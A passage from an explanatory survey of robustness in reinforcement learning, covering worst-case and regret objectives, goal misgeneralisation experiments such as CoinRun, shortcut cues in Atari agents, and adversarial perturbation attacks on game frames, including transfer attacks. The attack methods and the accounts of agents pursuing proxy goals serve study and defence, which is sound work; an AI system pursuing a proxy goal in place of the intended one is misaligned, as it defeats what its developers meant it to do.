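$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,[J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})] = (1-\lambda)\,J(\pi) + \lambda\, J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})$$

For λ between 0 and 1, this is the expected return when a fraction λ of episodes are under the worst attack. Setting λ to 0.5 therefore prepares the agent for attacks in half of all episodes. The weight on a smoothness penalty can't be interpreted as an attack frequency, because the penalty measures how much behaviour changes, not how much return is lost. In the bridge example, the agent trained with the smoothness penalty stops using the sign once λ exceeds 3.6. If all payoffs were ten times larger, that threshold would be 36.

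The bridge is an extreme case because the adversary can replace one reading of the sign with the other. Suppose instead that the sign is a lamp with brightness 1 for open and 0 for closed, and the adversary can shift the brightness by at most ε. With ε = 0.3, an open bridge always gives a reading of at least 0.7 and a closed one at most 0.3. An agent that crosses when the reading is above 0.5 earns 7.6 whatever the adversary does, so robustness does not reduce its reward.

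With ε = 0.7, the adversary can make the reading 0.5 whether the bridge is open or closed, and no policy can guarantee more than 4. But an agent that crosses only when the reading is above 0.7 never drives onto a closed bridge, and it still earns 7.6 without interference. A pure worst-case objective scores this agent the same as one that always detours, because both have a worst case of 4. Some overcaution is therefore avoidable, and it arises because the objective does not count ordinary performance. At ε = 1, however, the worst-case guarantee does conflict with ordinary performance.

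### Attempts to reduce the cost

Worst-case-aware training gives some weight to ordinary performance. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) presents WocaR-RL, which trains an additional network to estimate what each action would earn under the worst attack. The policy favours actions that do well on both the ordinary and worst-case estimates. The method calculates the worst case from limits on the policy's output, so it needs no attacked episodes. In the lamp example, this kind of objective separates the careful agent from the one that always detours, but in the original bridge example, the choice between them still depends on how the two estimates are weighted.

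Another possible objective is regret, which *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines as a policy's expected value without an adversary minus its value under attack. Training minimises the largest regret. The minimax regret of Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead compares a policy with the best possible one. At the bridge, an agent that always detours earns 4 with or without an adversary, so its regret under the 2023 definition is zero, and that objective selects the same overcautious policy. In longer tasks, the 2023 objective can steer the agent towards routes on which a false reading would do little harm.

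It is also hard to minimise regret exactly. Standard methods such as DQN build a good plan for the whole task from good plans for its later parts, but the policy with the smallest maximum regret cannot generally be built this way. The proposed algorithms therefore optimise approximations, and one trains against a range of capable adversaries.

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) attributes conservative behaviour to the assumption that an adversary is always present. Its method instead balances risk and reward according to a belief about the adversary that the agent forms from its observations. At the bridge, an agent that puts the chance of a manipulated sign at 10 per cent expects 6.68 from trusting the sign, so it crosses when the sign shows an open bridge. The approach depends on the belief being accurate, and an adversary could keep the agent's suspicion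 low by behaving honestly until a crossing matters.

Andam and colleagues replace the fixed weight with a constraint. One version maximises ordinary return while keeping the loss under attack below a fraction η of it:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) \le \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

Here π_k is the current policy. After each round of training, λ rises if the estimated loss exceeds the tolerance and falls if the loss is below it. The developer no longer has to search for λ, but must still choose η. At the bridge with η = 0.2, the best permitted policy crosses only about 9 per cent of the time when the sign shows "open". It earns 4.34 with an accurate sign and 3.47 with an adversarial one, so an agent with a tolerance of 20 per cent still loses most of the sign's benefit.

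Another version requires that worst-case return never fall from one update to the next. An agent that had already learned to always detour could never start relying on the bridge's sign, because any reliance on it would lower the agent's worst-case return below 4.

The researchers tested these methods on three simulated walking and running bodies and trained up to 2,328 differently configured attackers against each agent. For a two-legged walker, a fixed smoothness weight gave an average return of 6,129 without attack and 401 under the worst attack. The learned weight gave 5,763 and 3,866. By the same calculation as in the bridge example, the agent with the learned weight is the better choice if such attacks occur in more than about 10 per cent of episodes. For a one-legged hopper, however, the learned weight lowered the return without attack from 3,555 to 2,276 and did not improve it under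 attack (1,074 against 1,129).

The constraint does not guarantee a limit on the worst-case loss either, because training only estimates an upper bound on that loss, drops some terms, and uses the largest reward seen so far in place of the true maximum. When one agent trained with a tolerance η of 20 per cent faced the strongest attack, its return fell by 37 per cent, from 5,903 to 3,728. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the tolerance refers to discounted return and the tests measured total reward.

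### How much error a given policy tolerates

All these methods require the developer to choose the size of the possible error before training. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead start with a finished policy and a minimum acceptable return, and calculate the largest observation error at which the policy is still guaranteed to earn that return. The policy can come from any method, including rules written by hand.

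The calculation needs a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which the agent cannot see the state directly. An observation function *Z* gives the probability of each observation in each state. The error δ is how far these probabilities may differ from their assumed values. A larger δ allows every error that a smaller one allows, so the worst-case return never rises as δ grows. Repeatedly halving the search range can therefore find the limit.

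In the bridge example, the sign is assumed to be always right, and δ is the highest probability that it is in fact wrong. An agent that trusts the sign then has a worst-case return of 7.6 − 9.2δ. Suppose the developer wants at least 6. Bisection starts with δ = 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.1875, which give returns of 3.0, 5.3, 6.45 and 5.875, and converges on 0.174. If the developer would accept 4, the return from a detour, the sign can be wrong up to 39 per cent of the time. The developer learns from this how reliable the sign must be, without making the agent any more cautious.

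Kraske and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A "sticky" error depends only on the state and the action and stays the same over time, like that of a badly calibrated camera. A "non-sticky" error may also depend on what has happened so far, so it can exploit what the policy remembers. Sticky errors are a special case of non-sticky ones, so a policy can never tolerate more non-sticky error than sticky error. But if the policy has a limited memory, non-sticky errors are easier to analyse, because the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while for sticky errors it may grow exponentially.

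The programs handled models with tens of thousands of states. They used approximate values for speed, but the proofs of correctness assume exact ones. The method also needs an explicit list of states and observations with their probabilities. A warehouse robot with a few sensors may have such a model, but an agent that reads camera images usually does not.

### Changes outside the allowed set

A guarantee over *B*(*s*) covers only false observations in that set. The formulas use the transition probabilities and rewards from training. If ice makes the car slide or a new penalty lowers the reward for arriving late, the agent may fail even though every observation is accurate. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between their framework and the robust Markov decision process, in which the transitions vary.

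The usual choice of *B*(*s*) also limits each step separately. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, argue that real disturbances can build up over time, and that earlier defences for agents with safety limits do not cover this. In their attack, the permitted change from one perturbation to the next grows with the size of the last perturbation:

$$\bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\|, \qquad \|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar\epsilon_t$$

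With α = 0.5 and a first perturbation of 0.1, the second can reach 0.25 and the third 0.525. An agent prepared for perturbations of up to 0.1 therefore has no guarantee from the second step on. The defence estimates the highest safety cost an attack could cause, but the theorem about this estimate again assumes a fixed maximum perturbation radius.

Natural shifts can easily exceed the radius that a defence assumes. Andam and colleagues used limits of 0.05 to 0.15 on each reading. Suppose a car's probability of braking rises evenly from 0 in darkness to 1 in full daylight, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of 0.05 changes this probability by only 0.05, so the policy counts as smooth under the penalty. Yet between midnight and noon the car goes from never braking to always braking because of a feature irrelevant to the task. This may be why training with ATLA did not help in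 Ding and colleagues' daylight experiment.

A set *B*(*s*) that let the adversary turn day into night would cover this case. If the set allowed equally large changes to every reading, the car could no longer rely on its view of the traffic and would have to drive as if the road were always busy. Restricting these changes to brightness would protect the car without making it drive any worse, since the best action never depends on brightness. But a developer can restrict the set this way only after finding out that brightness is the irrelevant feature.

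## Experiments that put a misleading feature into training

A worst-case defence covers only the changes its developer allowed for, so it matters which features agents learn to depend on. Researchers can study this by planting a feature that correlates with reward in the training environment, then separating the two after training. Because they know which feature they planted, they can see whether the agent follows it or the task.

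### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a misleading feature into training in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and makes its way past obstacles and enemies. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. In the training levels, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels where the coin lay at a random spot within reach.

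The agent generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level, still dealing competently with obstacles and enemies. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills after a distribution shift but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its reward expressed. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about much worse outcomes than a less capable one.

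The skills carried over because an agent has to jump and dodge to reach either the coin or the end of the level, and there were too many different levels for it to memorise a sequence of moves. But the coin was always at the end during training, so running right and seeking the coin earned the same return. This corresponds to *p* = 0 in the earlier comparison of two driving policies. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour a proxy over the intended goal when the proxy is simpler to learn or gives more frequent feedback.

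They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and larger shares helped further. The simulated mouse of Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed a share of about 10 per cent before it stopped running to the corner, so the necessary share varies with the task and the training set-up. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end were not completely indifferent to it, because they missed it less often than an agent would if it could not see the coin and touched it only by accident.

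"Going to the end" could also mean several things, such as moving right or seeking the wall. To tell these apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so its policy was to move right. PPO also trains a critic, a network output that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it at any stage of a level. Someone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent was seeking the wall.

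In another of their games, the proxy was a useful step towards the goal. The agent had to collect keys and open chests, and only the chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although it could use only half of them.

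Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for telling a wrong goal from mere incompetence. It compares two explanations of a path τ through the environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The explanation on the left assumes an agent that pursues a reward function *R*. The one on the right assumes a fixed rule *d* that turns observations into actions without a goal. The η terms are prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the test and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal-seeking explanation.

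The researchers tried this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. For paths that led directly to the goal's old position, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the goal-seeking explanation and 30 under the other, which makes goal-seeking several million times as likely. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the explanation without a goal. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible as environments grow, so in CoinRun they had to judge from behaviour.

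### Which features an agent carries over to new objects

The coin experiment shows that an agent can learn a proxy, but it doesn't show which proxy to expect. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question using many agents that searched small mazes for an object, such as a red cross. Agents received a reward of +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. An agent that had encountered only red crosses could succeed by looking for red things or by looking for crosses.

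Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second object. This produced 12 + 96 = 108 agents for the main analysis. Another 190 agents, whose training also included distractor objects that gave no reward, brought the total to 298.

They placed two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Adding one new colour and two new shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which makes 276 pairs, and each agent was tested on each pair in 100 episodes. Training had not determined how an agent should choose between the two objects, so its choices might have been erratic.

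To check this, Brown and Young gave each object a score *V* for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

If A leads B by 400 points, the agent should choose A over B 91 per cent of the time. If B also leads C by 400, the agent should choose A over C 99 per cent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent with inconsistent preferences.

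Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct in 89.73 per cent of cases, averaged over all 298 agents and leaving out near-ties, so the agents' choices were largely consistent. Because the scores came from the same agents' choices, this figure does not measure how well anyone could predict those choices from the training.

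In the 108 agents of the main analysis, shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But the balance depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

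Preferences also persisted through later training. An agent trained to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and kept it from learning the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent could already find the red cross by its colour, so it had less reward to gain from learning the shape.

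Brown and Young built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict these preferences from the training history alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers *w* and simulates how training changes them. An object's value is

$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

where φ marks the object's colour and shape, and *S* is a table that Brown and Young fitted once for all agents. The table determines how fast agents learn each feature and how far learning about one feature affects others. If the maze contains only the goal, the model's agent reaches it with probability σ(*v*) = *e*ᵛ/(1 + *e*ᵛ).

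The simulated training raises this probability. It also includes an entropy bonus of weight τ, which rewards some randomness and keeps the value from growing forever. Learning stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, this is 1.43, or an 81 per cent chance of reaching the goal. If a training stage runs until learning stops, the value of any other object φ′ changes to

$$v_{\text{new}}(\phi') = v(\phi') + \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v(\phi_g)\right)\frac{\phi'^{\top} K \phi_g}{\phi_g^{\top} K \phi_g}, \qquad K = SS^{\top}$$

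Here φ_g is the goal of that stage, and *K* measures how similar two features are to the network. The term in brackets is the amount still to learn. The fraction is the share of that amount that carries over to each object that resembles the goal.

The next table shows this calculation with the fitted values, assuming for simplicity that all values start at zero. An object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values.

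| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

After training on the red diamond, the model already values a red cross at 0.60 because of its colour. Only 0.83 remains to be learned, and some of that is also credited to red, so the value of cross ends at 0.36 instead of 0.97. After training on the blue diamond, the model still has almost everything to learn about the red cross, and learning it hardly changes the values of blue and diamond.

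The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of pairs, or 79.03 per cent when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The corresponding figures for a version that used only the last training stage were 77.28 and 71.69 per cent. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order explains little of the overall variation, although it matters for goals that share a feature. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in a single stage, it still predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than chance.

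The preference for shape may not hold elsewhere, because these results come from one kind of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run per agent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Their network had a different design, and a thin line may have only a weak influence on an agent's choice, as the diamond did for Brown and Young's agents. A developer therefore cannot assume that a network will ignore colour just because another network did.

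### Agents that fail when a game gets easier

Agents also pick up misleading features that nobody planted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) looked for such features by testing agents trained on ordinary Atari games on altered versions, most of which are easier. Added difficulty could explain an agent's failure on a harder version, but not on an easier one. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites parts of a game's memory while it runs and offers more than 224 variations across more than 33 games.

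In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height nearly always indicates the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that agents use the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is. In the HackAtari version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The program detects this from the ball's horizontal speed, which it reads from memory, and keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height. The ball is still visible, and the agent only has to hit it.

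Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network, did not reveal the problem. They marked the ball and both paddles, so a viewer could easily have thought that the agents were tracking the ball. The researchers saw that the agents depended on the opponent only when they hid it or changed its behaviour and the agents' scores fell.

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. She earns points for reaching the joey, but also for punching enemies and collecting fruit. Delfosse and colleagues note that trained agents put fighting ahead of rescuing the joey. One variation removes the monkeys and coconuts, which makes the route safe but may leave an agent that has learned to look for fights with little to aim for. Because the score rewards fighting, the fault lies at least partly in the reward, whereas in Pong the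 reward is fine and the agent has learned to rely on the wrong part of the image.

Every algorithm did worse on average across the altered games. The researchers measured the change in score after subtracting a random player's score, so −100 per cent means that the agent played no better than one. IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that read raw images, but its score fell by more than 50 per cent on 10 of 15 selected games, each tested with one variation. It still averaged above expert human players over the wider set of variations, because it had started so far above them.

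About 130 people also played the 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played its original and altered versions for 15 minutes each. Their scores rose on 13 games and fell on two, Bankheist and MsPacman. The MsPacman variation changed the maze layout, and the researchers suggest that players were tired or had learned routes that no longer worked.

Agents that first convert the image into a list of objects were largely unaffected by changes of colour, but most changes to a game's rules still lowered their scores sharply. The best of them, SCoBots, chooses actions with decision trees, and its score fell by less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games. The list leaves out irrelevant visual detail, which helped against visual changes, but it can still include an opponent's paddle, and an agent can depend on the paddle's position as easily in a list as in an image.

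Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The human scores show that most of these variations are no harder for people. But their version of the road-crossing game Freeway has stationary cars, and a network that has never seen stationary cars may act badly just because the images are unfamiliar, even if it never relied on any particular feature. The evidence for shortcuts is strongest in Pong, where the researchers knew which cue the agents might be using and changed it directly.

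### One visual property at a time

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, separated such causes by changing only the picture. Their platform game has independent settings for its background, lighting, characters and other visual properties. The rules and rewards stay the same. In the terms of Wibowo and colleagues' taxonomy, only the observation mechanism shifts. With ξ for the visual settings, a policy π that reads images behaves in each true state *s* like the policy

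$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\,O_\xi(o \mid s)$$

where *O*_ξ(*o* | *s*) is the probability that the game draws state *s* as image *o*. Suppose the agent has to jump at some point, and it jumps there with probability 0.95 against a black background but only 0.2 against a purple one. The change of colour then has the same effect as replacing the agent with a worse player in the original game. Any loss of performance must come from the agent's response to the new picture.

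The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test conditions, and the two conditions in each pair differ in one visual property. For every pair, the researchers trained ten agents with PPO and recorded each agent's best result during training. The table gives averages for each group of pairs. Success means reaching the end of the level.

| Property changed | Pairs | Success in training conditions | Success in test conditions | Loss of distance |
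|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2.4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30.5% |
| Distracting figures | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4.0% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 20.8% |
| Image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 11.7% |
| Colour of the layout | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4.0% |

Filters and lighting were the most damaging. Filters change properties such as brightness, contrast and hue, and rotating the hue by 180 degrees was enough to cut the success rate by 98.8 per cent. Distracting figures did no harm when they were drawn from all 27 of the game's character designs. Skeleton figures around a skeleton agent cut its success rate by only 1.4 per cent, so resemblance to the agent is not enough to make a figure harmful. But when the agent was a plain teal circle, seven identical circles cut its success rate by 92.0 per cent.

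In many pairs the agent kept moving but did not finish. Darkening the edges of the image reduced the distance it covered by only 2.2 per cent but its success rate by 80.0 per cent. With random colour changes, the distance rose slightly while success fell by 91.3 per cent. The agent receives a reward for each new stretch of ground, minus small penalties for time, jumping and standing still. An agent that stops shortly before the end therefore collects most of the reward for progress, and a developer who measured only distance could miss the failure.

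The effect of the background depended on how varied it had been in training. Agents trained on a black background lost 98.9 per cent of their success rate when the background became purple, lime or indigo. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 18.8 per cent on the same test colours. Training on three background images eliminated the loss on another image. None of these agents had trained on the test backgrounds, so those trained on varied backgrounds had learned to ignore backgrounds more generally.

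The agents had trained only with a constant black background, which carries no information about reward and so is not a spurious feature in the sense of the daylight example. Adding variety to the backgrounds solves this problem, but it may not break a correlation. If each training colour came with its own level of danger, adding more colours would give the agent more cues to learn.

The averages also do not estimate how often visual changes break agents in general, because Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a trial run so that the benchmark would include both mild and severe failures. The test scores are optimistic because they use the best result from each training run, and a developer who cannot see the test conditions would not know when to stop training to get that result.

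### Minimax regret training

The coin experiment and the background tests suggest the same remedy: vary the feature in training. A developer who has not noticed the feature will not think of varying it. The minimax regret training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoids this problem by searching for levels on which the agent does badly, whatever the cause. The regret of policy π on level ℓ is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, \ell) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \ell) - J(\pi, \ell)$$

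and training looks for the policy whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible.

In the earlier driving example, a loss of 0.8 on one level in a thousand barely lowered the average return. The maximum regret is still 0.8, because it does not depend on how often the level occurs.

Suppose some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. If training brings maximum regret within ε of zero, the agent loses at most ε on each level, however rare. When ε is 0.1, this rules out a policy that pursues the proxy and loses 0.8 on a revealing level. The guarantee is weaker if two levels look the same to the agent but require different actions, because no policy can then have zero regret on both.

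Regret is also a better criterion for this search than low return. A search for the lowest return would favour mazes in which walls block the way to the cheese, and the agent learns nothing from them. These mazes have zero regret because no policy could do better.

In the experiments, an adversary selected training levels by their estimated regret. One version drew random levels, kept those with high estimates and trained the agent on them again. Another also made small changes to the levels it kept. Suppose the mouse has learned to run to the corner, and one maze in a thousand has its cheese elsewhere. Once the mouse has mastered the other mazes, this one has a higher estimated regret than they do, so the adversary can select it many times. The regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than standard training on randomly drawn levels, though they did not find a minimax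 regret policy in every case.

Estimating regret is part of the difficulty, because the best possible return is usually unknown. One option is to substitute the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. If the mouse always runs to the corner and never touches the cheese, its highest and current returns are both zero, so its estimated regret is zero, just as it would be in an unsolvable maze. The mouse has to stumble on the cheese at least once before this estimate can reveal the mistake.

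In the mouse's maze, the reward is correct on revealing levels, as assumed, because the program rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese wherever it lies. If the program instead rewarded reaching the corner, running there would be optimal and the regret would be zero, so the search would have no basis for selecting the maze. The search would also find no revealing levels if the level generator always put the cheese in the corner.

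### Features nobody thought to plant

Planting a misleading feature gives researchers more control than studying a finished agent. They can vary the strength of the correlation, as Langosco and colleagues did with the random coins, and find out how many counterexamples an agent needs. They can also test a defence fairly, because they know when it has succeeded. These experiments show that agents can come to depend on something irrelevant, but they do not measure how often this happens in agents in ordinary use.

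Someone who plants a misleading feature may still not know what the agent has learned. Placing the coin at the end tied the reward to the direction of travel, the wall and the edge of the level. Only a further experiment showed that the policy followed the direction and that the critic had learned something else. If a developer had guessed that the policy followed the wall and removed the wall, the policy would still have tended to move right.

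Experimenters also tend to choose features that people can name and program, such as colours, shapes and positions, but networks may use combinations that have no name. The game behind KAGE-Bench has 93 adjustable settings. Testing one alternative value of each takes 93 comparisons, but testing every pair of settings takes 4,278, and real camera images do not come with a list of settings. Brown and Young's model can likewise assign values only to the ten colours and shapes that they entered into it.

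The opponent's paddle in Pong is a rare case of a misleading feature that nobody planted and that researchers later identified. They had to suspect the paddle first and then change it, while the usual importance maps looked normal. An agent that passes every test with planted features may still depend on such a cue. Minimax regret training could correct such a dependence without anyone suspecting it, but only if the adversary can generate a game in which the paddle's position does not follow the ball's.

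## Experiments that attack what a trained agent observes

Researchers who plant a misleading feature have to think of it first. An attacker with a trained agent can instead use an optimiser to find the input changes that most alter the agent's actions. This may reveal dependences that nobody suspected, but only those that can be exposed by the kinds of change the attacker allows.

### Finding a harmful change to a game frame

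The sign method of Huang and colleagues moves every pixel of a frame by the same small amount, in whichever direction makes the agent's favourite action less likely. Agents trained with DQN need an extra step. DQN estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action and always takes the action with the highest value. A tiny change to the frame usually leaves that action in place, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore turns the values into probabilities and raises the loss *J*:

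$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad J = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$$

Here *a*\* is the highest-valued action in the unaltered frame. The loss grows as its lead over the other actions shrinks, even before another action overtakes it. Only the attacker uses these probabilities, and the agent still picks the action with the highest value.

Suppose that in some frame of Pong, the agent scores "up" 0.02 higher than "down", and that changing one of its 28,224 inputs by one unit changes this gap by 0.001 on average. If an attacker shifts every input by 0.001 in the direction that favours "down", the gap shrinks by 28,224 × 0.001 × 0.001, or about 0.028. This is more than the original gap, so the agent chooses "down".

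The attacker can also concentrate the same total change, about 28 units, on the few inputs that matter most. That is enough to turn 28 inputs from black to white, which is how the attack created the fake ball in Pong. For a given total change, this version lowered the agents' scores the most.

Another widely used attack, which Carlini and Wagner developed for image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that alters the action. It minimises

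$$c \cdot L(s_{\mathrm{adv}}) + \|s_{\mathrm{adv}} - s\|_2^2$$

where *L* falls as the network moves away from its original choice, and *c* sets how much this counts against the size of the change.

An attacker may not need access to the victim's network. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one agent and applied them to another playing the same game. The perturbations were less effective if the second agent had started from different random weights, and less effective still if it had learned with a different algorithm. They still lowered the score considerably in most games.

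### Small rotations, shifts and changes of brightness

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) challenged the common claim that defences against such perturbations make an agent robust in general. She altered the frames of Atari games in simple ways that required no knowledge of the agent. She rotated them by a few degrees, shifted them by one or two pixels, blurred them, added compression artefacts, tilted the perspective slightly, and changed brightness and contrast by replacing each pixel value *s* with α*s* + β.

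Her measure of damage, the impact, is the share of the achievable score that the agent loses:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\mathrm{Score}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{Score}_{\mathrm{altered}}}{\mathrm{Score}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{Score}_{\mathrm{min}}}$$

An impact of 1 means the agent scored the minimum for the game. She also measured how different each altered frame would look to a person, using a perceptual distance that compares the activations of the original and altered frames in an image-recognition network. The table gives each attack's impact on ordinary DQN agents, then its perceptual distance. The optimised attack is Carlini and Wagner's.

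| Game | Optimised attack | Perspective change | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.98 at 0.066 | 1.00 at 0.040 | 1.00 at 0.052 (1.4°) |
| JamesBond | 0.45 at 0.262 | 0.87 at 0.012 | 0.64 at 0.028 (1.6°) |
| Pong | 1.00 at 0.613 | 1.00 at 0.014 | 0.99 at 0.102 (3°) |
| Riverraid | 0.93 at 0.271 | 0.97 at 0.042 | 0.94 at 0.042 (1.8°) |
| TimePilot | 0.57 at 0.134 | 0.62 at 0.044 | 0.58 at 0.102 (5°) |

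The perspective change did at least as much damage as the optimised attack in every game, at a smaller perceptual distance. Most of the differences in damage are within the margin of error, but the differences in distance are large. Some natural changes were more visible than the optimised attack, as blurring was in BankHeist and TimePilot.

The comparison depends on the measure of distance. Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps the change in pixel values small, not the perceptual distance. If a white ball on a black background moves by one pixel, a person hardly notices, but some pixels change from black to white, which puts the frame far outside the usual allowed set *B*(*s*).

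Korkmaz then tested two defences, Radial and SA-DDQN, which adds the smoothness penalty to a version of DQN. She kept the settings that had already made the ordinary agents fail in BankHeist and Pong. Six changes, two games and three kinds of training give 36 results, and the impact was at least 0.88 in 34 of them. Nearly all the agents failed, so most of these results cannot show which training was better. The two exceptions were both SA-DDQN under blur. In BankHeist it lost 0.3 per cent of its score while the ordinary agent lost 98 per cent, and in Pong its impact was 0.81 against 1.00 for the ordinary agent.

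The evidence against the defences comes mainly from a second test, in which she changed the compression, brightness, rotation and contrast of the images by varying amounts. When she raised the brightness by between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained agent's performance collapsed, while the ordinary agent was almost unaffected. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, an increase of 3.1 is only about three times the one-level change that SA-DDQN is designed to withstand. She reports that adversarially trained agents did worse than ordinary ones across a wide range of settings.

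Her conclusion that ordinary training gives more robust agents goes beyond this evidence. She compared the defences with ordinary training in only two games at fixed settings, and both defences limit the change to each pixel. She also chose the strength of each change separately for each game. Natural shifts, such as a camera slipping, are not selected to do the most harm, so these tests fall somewhere between natural shift and attack. Some of the settings were not mild. In Riverraid she multiplied pixel values by 2.4 and subtracted 275, which on the same scale pushes every pixel darker than about 115 below zero. Still, the brightness test shows that an agent can become more fragile under an ordinary change while gaining protection against small optimised ones.

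### Where the sensitivity goes

One possible reason is that adversarial training shifts an agent's sensitivity to other parts of the input. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, computed the smallest perturbations that changed the actions of ordinary and SA-DDQN agents, then split each one into spatial frequencies, from high (fine patterns that vary from pixel to pixel) to low (smooth changes across the image). In three games, the perturbations for the SA-DDQN agents contained more low frequencies than those for the ordinary agents. SA-DDQN agents may therefore be more sensitive to smooth changes, such as a change in brightness.

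This would also fit the blur results, since blurring removes fine detail, which SA-DDQN may rely on less. But compression removes fine detail too, and in Pong it harmed the defended agents slightly more than the ordinary one, so frequency is at best part of the explanation.

In the same experiments, Korkmaz mapped which pixels mattered by setting them to zero one at a time. The map records how much value the agent would lose by following the altered image:

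$$K(i,j) = Q(s, a^*) - Q\big(s, \arg\max_a Q(Z_{ij}(s), a)\big)$$

*Z*ᵢⱼ(*s*) is the frame with pixel (*i*, *j*) blacked out. If the blackout does not change the action, *K* is zero. In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was most sensitive to a part of the screen that the player can never enter. The SA-DDQN agent was sensitive to one column of pixels instead. In BankHeist, both agents were sensitive to pixels around the fuel gauge, which matters because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out.

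The defended agents' sensitivity was also concentrated in fewer pixels. Korkmaz measured this by dividing the sum of the map's absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares. For a map with *k* equally important pixels and zeros elsewhere, this ratio is √*k*. In Pong, the ratio was 49.8 for the ordinary agent and 1.95 for the defended one, equivalent to about 2,480 and four equally important pixels. A second map, based on changes in action probabilities, showed almost no difference in concentration, so the finding depends on how one measures sensitivity.

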